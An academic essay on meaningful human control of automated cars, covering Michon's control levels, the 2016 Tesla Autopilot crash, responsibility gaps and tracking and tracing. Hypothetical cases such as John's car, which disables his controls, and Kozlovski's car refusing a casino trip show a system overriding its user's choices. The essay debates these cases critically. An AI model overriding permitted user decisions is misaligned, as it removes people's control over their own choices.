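The driver who supervises a partially automated car is the hardest case, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe her in two ways. They first suggest that the car might be modelled as taking over the operational and tactical levels and leaving her with strategic control, but later observe that the car returns to her direct control whenever she touches the wheel or the pedals. These descriptions are compatible if the first concerns who is performing a task and the second concerns whose input the car would follow. The software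 steers, but the car would follow the driver if she moved the wheel, so on the counterfactual reading she has operational control the whole time, as the coasting driver does.

If the driver falls asleep, the wheel and pedals still work, so a test that measures only how the car responds once a pedal is pressed gives her the same scores. Under Frankfurt's requirement that she be prepared to intervene, she loses operational and tactical control when she falls asleep, although the car may keep driving towards the destination she chose.

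## Objections to the definition and possible replies

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio criticise the definition soon after stating it. They call it "lowly demanding" and warn that applying it to automated cars could cause safety problems and responsibility gaps. They then recommend a stronger notion without considering how someone might defend the weaker one. A defender therefore has to construct most of the replies, drawing partly on the published debate on responsibility gaps.

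### Loose reins

Their main complaint is that the definition counts people as in control while they hold "very loose reins". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Under the definition, a person controls a system even if it responds to nothing except her plans.
2. A system can carry out her plans through processes that she neither understands nor steers.
3. Someone in this position can't tell when the system is about to do something she would reject, and couldn't stop it anyway.
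4. Anyone who hears that she is "in control" will assume that she can do both.

If all four hold, the definition encourages people to rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist. A shipping case gives some idea of the danger. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe ship operators who use dynamic positioning, which automatically holds a vessel in place. The operators called their work "99% boredom and 1% panic". The ship presumably did what they planned until something went wrong, when many alarms sounded at once and the operators struggled to get an overview.

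Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't consider the obvious reply that premise 4 is about a careless summary of the definition. A proper report on the passenger with the touch screen would give her score at each level, including the zero for operations, and nobody who read it would expect her to brake for a child. Readers would be misled only if they were told just that she is "in control".

Premise 3 also proves less about safety than it seems to. A taxi passenger has equally loose control of the car, but her ride is reasonably safe because the driver has tight control. A report should therefore cover every agent who controls the vehicle. Safety is a concern when no competent agent handles the manoeuvres and operations.

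Even a complete report would leave out how well people understand the system. Suppose an engineer and a salesman own the same model of car, and only the engineer knows that it can't detect vehicles crossing its path. The cars respond equally well, so both owners get the same scores, but the salesman is in more danger. The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are a real example. Calvert and colleagues attribute them to faulty sensors and to a poorly designed and tested automatic control system, which the pilots did not understand or even know was on board. On an ordinary flight, these aircraft would probably have scored well at all three levels. A level-by-level report isn't misleading, but people also need to know how well users understand a system to judge how safe it is.

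### Human and artificial controllers

Software can control a car under the definition, just as a person can. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object that this obscures a key difference, because only humans can bear responsibility for a technical system's mistakes. Their argument also assumes that people decide who is responsible by asking who was in control. If only software was in control, they will find nobody who can answer for the harm, which leaves a responsibility gap.

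The claim about responsibility is fairly secure in law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for example, points out that an AI system lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. The link between control and responsibility goes back at least to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which introduced the term "responsibility gap" and argued that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she has control over her behaviour and its consequences. For Matthias, control includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.

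According to Matthias, the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies how the machine will behave. The manual can be implicit, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias argued that as machines keep learning after they leave the factory, there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can say that nobody could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters in use. The error is not a simple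 product flaw either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

A defender can answer that control is only one condition of responsibility. Calvert and colleagues, though not defending the definition, treat control as one prerequisite for responsibility and knowledge of the system as another. Software can therefore meet the control condition without meeting the others. People already think this way about animals. A sheepdog has some control over a flock, but if the sheep trample a garden, the neighbour holds the farmer responsible.

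Accident investigators also need a notion of control that covers software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), called for cars to record their "control status" so that investigators can tell a driver's control actions from automated ones. The NTSB does not assign fault, but it has to establish who or what was steering, and it could hardly do so with a definition that allowed only human controllers.

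How much a definition of control could help with a responsibility gap depends on the kind of gap. Calvert and colleagues describe four kinds, which the two philosophers who proposed the 2019 definition distinguished in a later paper. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | Nobody can fairly take the blame for a bad outcome | A car learns on the road to brake late, and nobody could have foreseen it |
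| Moral accountability gap | People become less able to understand and explain what they do | A driver can't explain why her car changed lanes under her supervision |
| Public accountability gap | Citizens can't get an explanation for a public agency's decision | A city can't tell residents why its traffic software sends lorries down their street |
| Active responsibility gap | People who design or use a system don't see, or can't meet, their duties | Designers rely on drivers to watch the road, and drivers rely on the car |

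Calvert and colleagues tie all four responsibility gaps to control, but the tie seems closest for the culpability gap, the one Matthias described. A car can respond perfectly to a person who still cannot explain its software or does not know that she has a duty to watch it. A stricter definition of control would close these gaps only if it also required people to understand the system.

The definition can also put too much blame on a human. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the system, typically its operator, absorbs the blame for failures of the wider organisation and technology. A driver who supervises partial automation is easy to blame in this way because she has full operational control on the counterfactual reading. *Meaningful human control* (2021) offers a partial remedy by proposing that a person's responsibility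 should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. The definition needs a supplement like this because it covers how a car responds to an input but not whether a tired person could have made that input in time.

Some writers would reject an earlier step in the objection. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not produce a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. Matthias himself describes a case in which the lack of a responsible person does little harm. A technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the radio signal takes 20 minutes, and society bears the loss. Others are more pessimistic. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that accountability is impossible under certain formally specified conditions, while *The Start Button Problem* (2025)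 finds no consensus on any solution to the moral side of the problem. A new definition of control wouldn't settle this disagreement about responsibility.

### Manufacturers and regulators as agents

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also object that classical accounts of control focus on the controller's capacity to interact with a vehicle. A car's behaviour also depends on its manufacturer, road designers and lawmakers. If the definition leaves them out, an inquiry that relies on it will miss some of the people who could have prevented a crash.

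But the definition refers to an "agent", which need not be a driver. In September 2016, less than five months after the Florida crash, Tesla updated the software of its whole fleet. According to the NTSB, the update shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel without a warning, and made the system switch off automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings. If Tesla had chosen a different limit, all of these cars would have behaved differently. By the counterfactual test, then, Tesla had some control over many cars that other people owned and drove. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the US road safety regulator's summary of its own inquiry into the crash, counts 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from the model years 2014 to 2016.

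A regulator can also meet this definition of control. The NTSB mentions a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe rule requiring lane-keeping systems to warn a driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute. If a manufacturer complies, its cars respond to the Commission's plans.

This reply is only partly new. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that a company, a society or a state can control a system, but they present this as an advantage of their own theory over Michon's model. They don't mention that the definition they drew from the model already allows it.

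The extension fits Michon's model much less well. The model's strategic level covers one person's decisions about a trip, but neither Tesla's plan for its fleet nor a traffic law has a destination. One could add a level above strategy, since a law constrains a driver's plans much as her plans constrain her manoeuvres. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place norms and values there and acknowledge that this goes beyond Michon. Michon also wanted to explain the processing in a driver's mind, whereas a company's plan may be spread over many employees, none of whom knows all of it.

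Another problem with reading "agent" so widely is that the list of controllers gets long, since the engineer who designed a junction influences every car that crosses it. The definition doesn't rank these controllers or identify the people to whom a car ought to respond. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb has a strong interest in what the car does, but she counts as a controller only if it happens to respond to her. The replacement that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio favour requires a system to respond to the relevant people, so somebody has to decide who they are.

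### The 2016 Tesla crash in Florida

On Saturday 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off in his Tesla Model S for his next job in North Carolina. The NTSB reconstructed his trip from the car's records, which only Tesla could retrieve and interpret.

The driver used Autopilot, Tesla's name for a group of driver-assistance systems, for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. It held a set speed, kept its distance from any vehicle ahead and steered within the lane. This made the car a Level 2 vehicle, so he was supposed to watch the road throughout. According to the owner's manual, he had to keep his hands on the wheel at all times and use the steering function only on "highways and limited-access roads". The software didn't enforce the restriction on roads, and he used Autopilot on two that had ordinary junctions and driveways.

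The car used torque on the steering wheel as a proxy for the driver's attention. It detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time Autopilot was active. The longest it went between alerts without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The instrument panel displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of these warnings progressed to a chime. If he had ignored the chime, a louder one would have followed, then a last visual warning, and then the car would have stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The warnings never reached the second chime, evidently because he touched the wheel in time.

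The table gives the main events. Some of the times come from subtracting the intervals in the NTSB report from the time of the impact.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:55:23 | The trip begins |
| About 4:30 | The car slows almost to a stop and he drives manually for a moment, then switches automatic steering on again |
| 4:34:21 | He sets the cruising speed to 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph over the limit; this is his last input |
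| 4:34:38 | From here on, the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| 4:36:02 | The car comes over a slight crest, and he and the driver of an oncoming lorry could now see each other |
| 4:36:12.7 | The car hits the side of the lorry's trailer, as the lorry turns left across its path |
| 4:36:21 | The car hits a utility pole and its airbags deploy |

The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and travelled another 910 feet (277 metres). The Tesla's driver died of head injuries, while the lorry driver was unhurt. Neither the Tesla's driver nor its software had braked or steered to avoid the collision. Autopilot, the collision warning and the automatic emergency brake all failed to identify the lorry, and Tesla had not designed any of them to deal with crossing traffic. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, because emergency brakes of that generation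 were meant to prevent rear-end collisions.

The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, mechanical failure or bad road design, and none that alcohol or other drugs had impaired the Tesla driver. The lorry driver had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but the investigators couldn't determine whether it impaired him. They concluded that each driver had enough time to prevent the collision. They named the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which they attributed to overreliance on automation. In their view, Autopilot's design contributed because it let the Tesla driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. They also judged steering torque a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. They could not establish why the Tesla driver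 wasn't paying attention.

Tesla's software update did not end such crashes. Another driver died in March 2019 when his car, with Autopilot engaged, hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

### Conflicting aims

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analyse the 2016 crash as a conflict between two of the driver's aims, handing over operational control and arriving safely. The car served only the first, and Tesla had not designed it to detect the conflict. Yet the car would have responded to the brake, so under the definition the driver was in control of it until the crash. This looks like a counterexample to the definition if control of a machine should mean that it serves its controller's aims.

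It looks less like one when we take the levels separately. At the operational level, the car would have responded to the driver. Suppose he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, a typical rate for hard braking on a dry road. From 74 mph he would have needed about 128 metres to stop, so he could have started reacting as late as about four seconds before the impact. At the strategic level, the car didn't respond to his plan to arrive safely, because Autopilot received only a lane and a speed from his plans.

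The definition describes the crash fairly well: control was available at the operational level but failed at the strategic level. The crash does count against the reading on which the highest score determines how much control someone has. If Frankfurt's condition is added, the inattentive driver lacks even operational control. Calvert and colleagues argue more generally that a driver may have operational control, meaning they can work the steering and brakes, and still lack meaningful control in an emergency. They cite a finding that drivers need from 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car.

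Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also seem to get one fact wrong in their 2019 paper. They write that the driver didn't react to the car's repeated requests, and suggest that the car could then have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. According to the NTSB data, he reacted enough to silence every warning. The car already had a procedure for stopping, though in the travel lane, and his touches on the wheel kept it from starting. A better procedure wouldn't have helped unless the car could also detect that a driver with his hand on the wheel wasn't watching the road.

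It's also doubtful that his aims conflicted in the ordinary sense. The NTSB concluded that he relied too heavily on the automation and did not understand its limits. He probably believed he could leave the driving to the car and still arrive safely. If so, he had two compatible aims and a false belief, and his case belongs with the objection about loose reins.

The conflict is clearer when a tired driver wants to be home tonight and also wants to get there alive. Her eyes are closing, but she keeps her foot on the accelerator. A car that keeps going because she is pressing the pedal responds to her operation, while one that slows down and pulls over responds to her plan to get home alive. Each car meets the definition at one level only, and neither the definition nor a level-by-level report establishes which response gives her more control. The account that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose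 instead can include a rule of priority, but somebody still has to judge which of her aims should take priority.

### Plans that the system shapes

The last objection is that a system can respond fully to an agent's plan even when someone else has largely decided what that plan is. Suppose a passenger asks a driverless taxi for a pharmacy and accepts the one suggested on the screen, which pays the taxi company for customers. The taxi responds fully to her plan, since it would have gone to any other pharmacy she chose, but the company has largely decided what her plan would be. The 2019 paper doesn't discuss this objection, although philosophers of free will discuss similar cases in which a manipulator implants the desires on which a person then acts.

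The argument has two premises: the counterfactual test ignores how a person came to have her plan, and a person has less control than a perfect score on the test suggests if someone else has shaped her plans for their own ends.

The 2016 crash offers some evidence that a product can shape its users' plans, though no evidence of deliberate manipulation. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the name "Autopilot" may lead the public to think they needn't pay attention. Airline pilots, by contrast, know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying. The Board's chairman joined the statement, but it isn't one of the report's findings, and Hart cites no data on what drivers believe. The manual could have corrected the impression, since its ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions, but Hart doubted that many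 owners read it. If they don't, the manual can hardly transfer control to them in the way Matthias described.

A defender could apply the definition twice. Let $y$ be the pharmacy that the company wants the passenger to visit and $x(y)$ the plan she forms after seeing its suggestion. In the notation of the counterfactual test, the taxi's behaviour is then

$$B(x(y)).$$

The taxi follows her when she changes $x$, but her plan usually changes to fit when the company changes $y$, so the company also influences the taxi through her. If she accepts the first suggestion on 18 of 20 trips, whatever it is, her strategic score is still 1, but the company has a score of $18/20 = 0.9$. The definition can therefore reveal the company's influence if someone thinks to test for it.

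The test separates manipulation from honest advice. Like manipulation, a navigation system's truthful report of a closed road changes the driver's plan, but the report depends on whether the road is closed and would be the same whatever the company wanted.

The definition doesn't detect influence that nobody intended. If the name "Autopilot" led drivers to stop watching the road, they were not following Tesla's plan, since Tesla told them in the manual to do the opposite. Applying the definition a second time would reveal no hidden controller, yet these drivers would have based their plans on a false picture of the car. Detecting this would require asking whether they would have kept the same plans if they had understood what the car could do, and the definition sets no condition on what a controller understands.

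## Control as responsiveness to reasons, the proposed replacement

The account of meaningful human control that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer sets a condition on what people understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based it on the philosophy of free will, where the usual question is what control a person must have over her actions to deserve blame for them.

### Guidance control

Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because it doesn't tie responsibility to a special human power to act independently of causes. A theory that tied responsibility to such a power might imply that responsibility disappears as soon as someone hands a decision to a machine.

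Their source is a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. (Frankfurt used "guidance" to explain what makes a movement an action, not what makes somebody responsible for one.) Guidance control has two parts, both concerning the mechanism behind the action, which is roughly the process by which the person decides.

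The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. If there were strong reasons to act differently, it would lead the agent to recognise them and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees an injured person in the street may recognise that he ought to go out and help, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult to act on that reason.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. She makes it her own by seeing that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and by basing these beliefs on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she knowingly relied on the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but through a process that isn't hers.

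Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism that actually operates, rather than whether the person could have brought about another outcome. This could change the verdict on the taxi passenger who chose the hospital while a remote operator stood ready to send her there anyway. On the counterfactual reading of the 2019 definition, the car did not respond to her plan. But the process that produced the trip would have taken her to the airport if she had chosen it and nobody had interfered, so on Fischer and Ravizza's test she has control. It's less clear that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reach the same verdict, because they widen the mechanism to include the people who run the system, and the operator is one of them.

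### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on what goes on in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn each part of guidance control into a condition the system must meet.

The tracking condition, which comes from responsiveness to reasons, requires a system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software and hardware lies between a person and the final effects. A more precise version of the condition borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows that $P$ only if $P$ is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true.

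Suppose a tennis fan sees Roger Federer win match point on television, switches off and concludes that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. He is, but rain had interrupted this year's final and the broadcaster was showing last year's, which he also won against the same opponent. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but she would have held it even if Federer had lost this year, so it isn't knowledge. The second computer in the boot of the self-driving car had a similar defect, since its commands matched the car's movements but had no effect on them. An image classifier that separates wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background has it too, because its answers are right only as long as no husky is photographed in the snow.

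Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both facts and reasons. A weapon system that reports whether children are present at a target must give its users true beliefs about this. Its behaviour must also follow the moral reasons that people have given the facts, so it should behave differently if the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives.

The tracing condition comes from ownership. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is called tracing because people trace responsibility back in time. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he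 chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

The same person must meet both requirements of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume the commanders are responsible for any decision to use it. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The programmers meet one requirement and the commanders meet the other, but nobody meets both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap. The condition also distinguishes the engineer from the salesman, although both got the same scores under Michon's notion. The salesman fails it because he doesn't know his car's limits, while the engineer meets it if she also accepts responsibility for what her car does.

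These demands create duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot who will rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check in advance, or have others check for him, that it will let him do what he should do in an emergency. Its designers ought not to make this check unduly difficult.

### What changes from Michon's notion

| | Michon's notion of control | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|
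| What the system responds to | Plans, manoeuvres or operations | Relevant moral reasons |
| Whose they are | Any agent's, human or not | Those of the relevant people, such as drivers, designers and lawmakers |
| What counts as the system | The vehicle | The vehicle, the people, the roads and the rules |
| What somebody must understand | Nothing | The system's capabilities and their own responsibility |

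If an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can build the car a separate lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a way to bring the car under meaningful human control, because the wider system then avoids situations the car can't handle. Under Michon's notion, a passenger's scores would stay about the same, since the car would respond to her just as it did before.

Including more agents is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2019 definition already allows manufacturers and regulators to be controllers. The word "relevant" changes more, because a car can now fail by ignoring someone it should respond to, such as the pedestrian at the kerb.

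The account doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant, or which ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. They also set no general threshold for how responsive a system must be, and suggest that a robot in healthcare should respond to signs of distress more reliably than one in a shop.

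### The scale of reasons

In their 2019 paper, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that designers will choose reasons arbitrarily if "relevance" is left vague. They therefore order reasons by how closely each one influences a system's behaviour, and call this ordering the proximity scale.

The idea comes from the philosophy of action. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. These intentions differ in how close they are to action. Michael Bratman later argued that intentions for the future are typically parts of plans. They resist reconsideration to some extent, and people use them to coordinate their actions over time and with each other. Alfred Mele, summarising Bratman, called intentions for the present moment proximal and intentions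 for later ones distal.

Michon's levels fit this division quite well. His strategic tasks correspond to distal intentions and his operational tasks to proximal ones. His tactical level has no counterpart, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard the scale as continuous, so it matters little whether we divide it into two classes or three. They extend the scale beyond one person's plans by drawing on Joseph Raz, who argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action because, like plans, they structure the intentions closer to behaviour. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* uses a similar scheme to study Tesla users, with moral reasons alongside strategic, tactical and operational ones.

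The table places the woman with the hospital appointment on the scale.

| Reason | Michon's level | Term in the philosophy of action | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press the accelerator now | Operational | Proximal intention | Driver |
| To join the ring road behind the lorry | Tactical | Between proximal and distal | Driver |
| To reach the hospital by nine | Strategic | Distal intention or plan | Driver or passenger |
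| To obey the speed limit | None | Norm (Raz) | Government or society |

A reason's distance from behaviour depends on both time and complexity. Distal reasons are usually further from the behaviour in time, and they contain simpler reasons as parts. Going home includes taking a certain road, which includes braking and steering at a junction. A person can hold a distal reason without holding any of its parts. Most passengers, for example, intend to get home but have no view on when to brake.

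Only the order of the reasons matters, which is why the vehicle on Mars doesn't upset the scale. Suppose the intention to steer away from a crater and the plan to reach the next site both arrive from Earth 14 minutes late. If their distances in time would otherwise be $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1 < d_2$, then

$$d_1 + 14 < d_2 + 14,$$

so the intention to steer is still the closer of the two. This works only if the delay is the same for both. If the vehicle stores the plan on board but waits for steering commands from Earth, the plan may affect its behaviour sooner than a new command does. The order then depends on complexity, which the 2019 paper describes but doesn't measure.

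### Two rules for conflicting reasons

To show how a designer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a procedure with two rules for a highly automated car:

1. The car may act on any reason that does not clash with a more distal one, and on no others.
2. Of the reasons that rule 1 allows, the car acts on the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two stories. In the first, Lucy is driving home by hand on a foggy winter night, because she dislikes technology and doesn't want to use her expensive car's autopilot. She can't see that a wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck. She then slows down and pulls over to see what has happened.

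John is on his way home at around the same time, with the autopilot on. His car drives slowly round the wreck and starts to pull over. He knows he has a duty to help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both controls, pulls over with its hazard lights on and sends an emergency call. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go and help.

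| Driver | Reason, from proximal to distal | Conflict with a more distal reason? | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | To keep driving straight ahead | Yes, with getting home safely | Refuses |
| Lucy | To drive by hand | Not until she nears the wreck | Lets her drive, then intervenes |
| Lucy | To get home safely | No | Steers round the wreck |
| John | To accelerate away | Yes, with the duty to help | Refuses |
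| John | To go home without stopping | Yes, with the duty to help | Refuses |
| John | To help the victims, as the law requires | No | Pulls over and calls for help |

The rules explain why the most distal reason takes priority in both stories. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ be the reasons, from the most proximal to the most distal. Rule 1 allows $r_i$ only if it conflicts with no $r_j$ for which $j > i$. No reason is more distal than $r_n$, so rule 1 always allows $r_n$, and the car never acts on a reason that conflicts with it. If a law banned manual driving as unsafe, the same rules would stop Lucy from touching the wheel, even on a clear road.

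A reason in the middle of the scale has less protection. Suppose a driver wants to take a scenic road, collect a parcel on the way and be home within an hour. The scenic road takes 40 minutes, the direct road takes 30, and collecting the parcel adds 25 to either. Any two of these aims are compatible, so rule 1 allows the scenic road. But all three together would take 65 minutes, so the car later has to skip the parcel to meet the deadline. The most proximal reason has then defeated a more distal one. A designer could prevent this by checking each reason against all the more distal ones together.

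Read literally, Rule 1 also lets a plan block a smaller wish after the car has rejected the plan. If a driver can't visit a friend because the police have closed the road, the car would still refuse to stop for coffee because stopping would make her late for the visit.

A deeper problem is that a more distal reason isn't necessarily more important. Suppose a driver has resolved to use as little fuel as possible this year, but now wants to turn back because she has left the oven on. Her reason for turning back is more proximal than her resolution to save fuel, so the car drives on. A defender would reply that she also has a distal reason to keep her house from burning down. That is true, but it means that the car's response depends on how we describe her reasons. Donald Davidson observed that we can describe the same action narrowly or broadly, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this "accordion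 effect" when they explain a turn of the wheel by a driver's wish to be well rested and do well in her profession. John could explain his foot on the accelerator in the same way. The procedure gives a definite answer only after somebody has decided how to describe each reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that the procedure puts safety and social rules above individual freedom, and that other policies could give some proximal reasons priority and leave users with more control. They don't advocate cars that force people to help at accidents, and they think reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. A car that obeyed John would also be tracking somebody's reasons, so the scale can't show whether his car did the right thing.

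### How more automation can mean more human control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control. Dual-mode cars respond reliably to proximal reasons, since they slow down when a competent driver brakes. They respond less reliably to distal reasons such as getting home alive, and in the 2016 Tesla crash the software failed to respond to that reason. A car would need better automation to respond to such plans as reliably as it responds to the pedals. More automation would then mean better tracking, provided that its designers designed it to respond to the relevant reasons.

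The claim seems right, but it doesn't depend on replacing Michon's notion. Better automation can also raise a passenger's strategic score under the 2019 definition, because the car carries out more of her plans. The two views differ in how they treat what she loses. If the designers remove the steering wheel, her operational score falls to 0, but under the tracking condition this may not matter, because her intention to turn the wheel may not be a relevant reason.

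The "human" in "human control" can also be someone other than the person in the car. Compared with an ordinary car, John's car is more responsive to lawmakers and accident victims and less responsive to John. Saying only that human control has increased hides the fact that John has lost some.

### Reasons people have and reasons that count

The word "reason" is ambiguous, as Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On Davidson's account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

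This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons, since either kind of reason can fall anywhere on the proximal-distal scale. A driver can be wrong about whether steering right will take her off the motorway, or about whether getting home early will help her career. Strictly speaking, the 2019 paper lists neither kind, because intentions, plans and goals aren't reasons, but Veluwenkamp reads it and most of the related literature as concerned with motivating reasons or something close to them.

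Let $f$ be the facts, $m$ the reasons a person has in mind, and $n(f)$ the reasons that the facts give her. The motivating reading requires the system's behaviour to fit $m$ and change when $m$ changes. The normative reading requires it to fit $n(f)$ and change when the facts change. The reasons $m$ and $n(f)$ differ when she is mistaken or isn't paying attention. In the 2016 crash, the lorry across the road was a reason to brake whether or not the driver had noticed it.

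Veluwenkamp argues for the normative reading by appealing to Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the source of the account. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, because she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one. Fischer and Ravizza would say that she lacks control, because she can't act on her good reasons to stop. If tracking takes its appeal from their theory, it should concern the same kind of reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the account to AI systems that act on a user's behalf, also adopts the normative reading. It notes that such a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones.

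However, the normative reading can make a machine overbearing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The facts count heavily against the trip, but it's doubtful that a car should refuse to make it. It seems much more acceptable for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. One remedy Kozlovski discusses is to fix in advance which moral matters a car may consider, and to exclude the choice of destination. This would probably handle the gambler, though somebody still has to decide which matters to include.

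Veluwenkamp then argues that the normative reading commits its holders to a controversial view in ethics. The argument depends on whether a reason belongs to a particular person. If a woman visits her mother because it is her mother, her reason is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. If her only reason is that the visit will produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone in a position to produce as much happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The argument runs as follows:

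1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

To see why premise 3 is plausible, suppose a car brakes for a child. On a utilitarian view, the designer and the operator have the same reason to want it to brake. So we can't tell which of them to hold responsible just from knowing that the car tracks that reason.

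A defender of the account could accept the conclusion and reject utilitarianism, but the conclusion would also conflict with many other moral theories, which treat at least a large share of reasons as agent-neutral. She could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are mental states, but then she could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up premise 2. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would identify who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also treats the worry as real for any reading that bases responsibility on tracking alone.

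Giving up premise 2 seems the best of these options. It is close to Fischer and Ravizza's own view, in which ownership connects a mechanism to a person. A defender could instead try to save the premise by asking whose recognition of a reason made a difference. If the car brakes for children only because its designer thought of them and programmed it to do so, the designer has some control over the braking even if everyone shares her reason. But this reply identifies her by a mental state, so it also brings back something like motivating reasons.

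### Wood's thermostat and blind shots

The tracking condition may be too strict. Wood (2026) gives the example of his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F (about 22°C) and which keeps the room at that temperature. He regards it as under his meaningful control even though it can't track reasons of any kind, including moral ones. If a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room is coming to a meeting, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat doesn't respond to that reason.

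To answer the objection that this device is merely automatic, Wood imagines a more sophisticated one that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature and his colleague suffers. Wood insists that the thermostat is still under his control, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning. He has failed in an obligation, perhaps because he is forgetful.

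His other case is a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter doesn't control exactly where the bullets land but clearly controls the gun, in a grossly negligent and criminal way. Wood argues that if we denied this, we would also have to say that a soldier loses meaningful control whenever the wind diverts a shot. He adds that nothing in international law requires a weapon to track reasons, and he looks for control over weapons mainly in limits that people set before use.

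A defender can first reply that tracking is a condition on the whole system, not on the device. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call it a common misunderstanding that the machine itself must recognise reasons, because the people in the system can do this. A thermostat and an attentive host together respond well to a guest's illness. This reply works for an ordinary thermostat, but it is weaker when the setting can't be changed after the morning, because nobody in the system can then respond to what they learn at noon.

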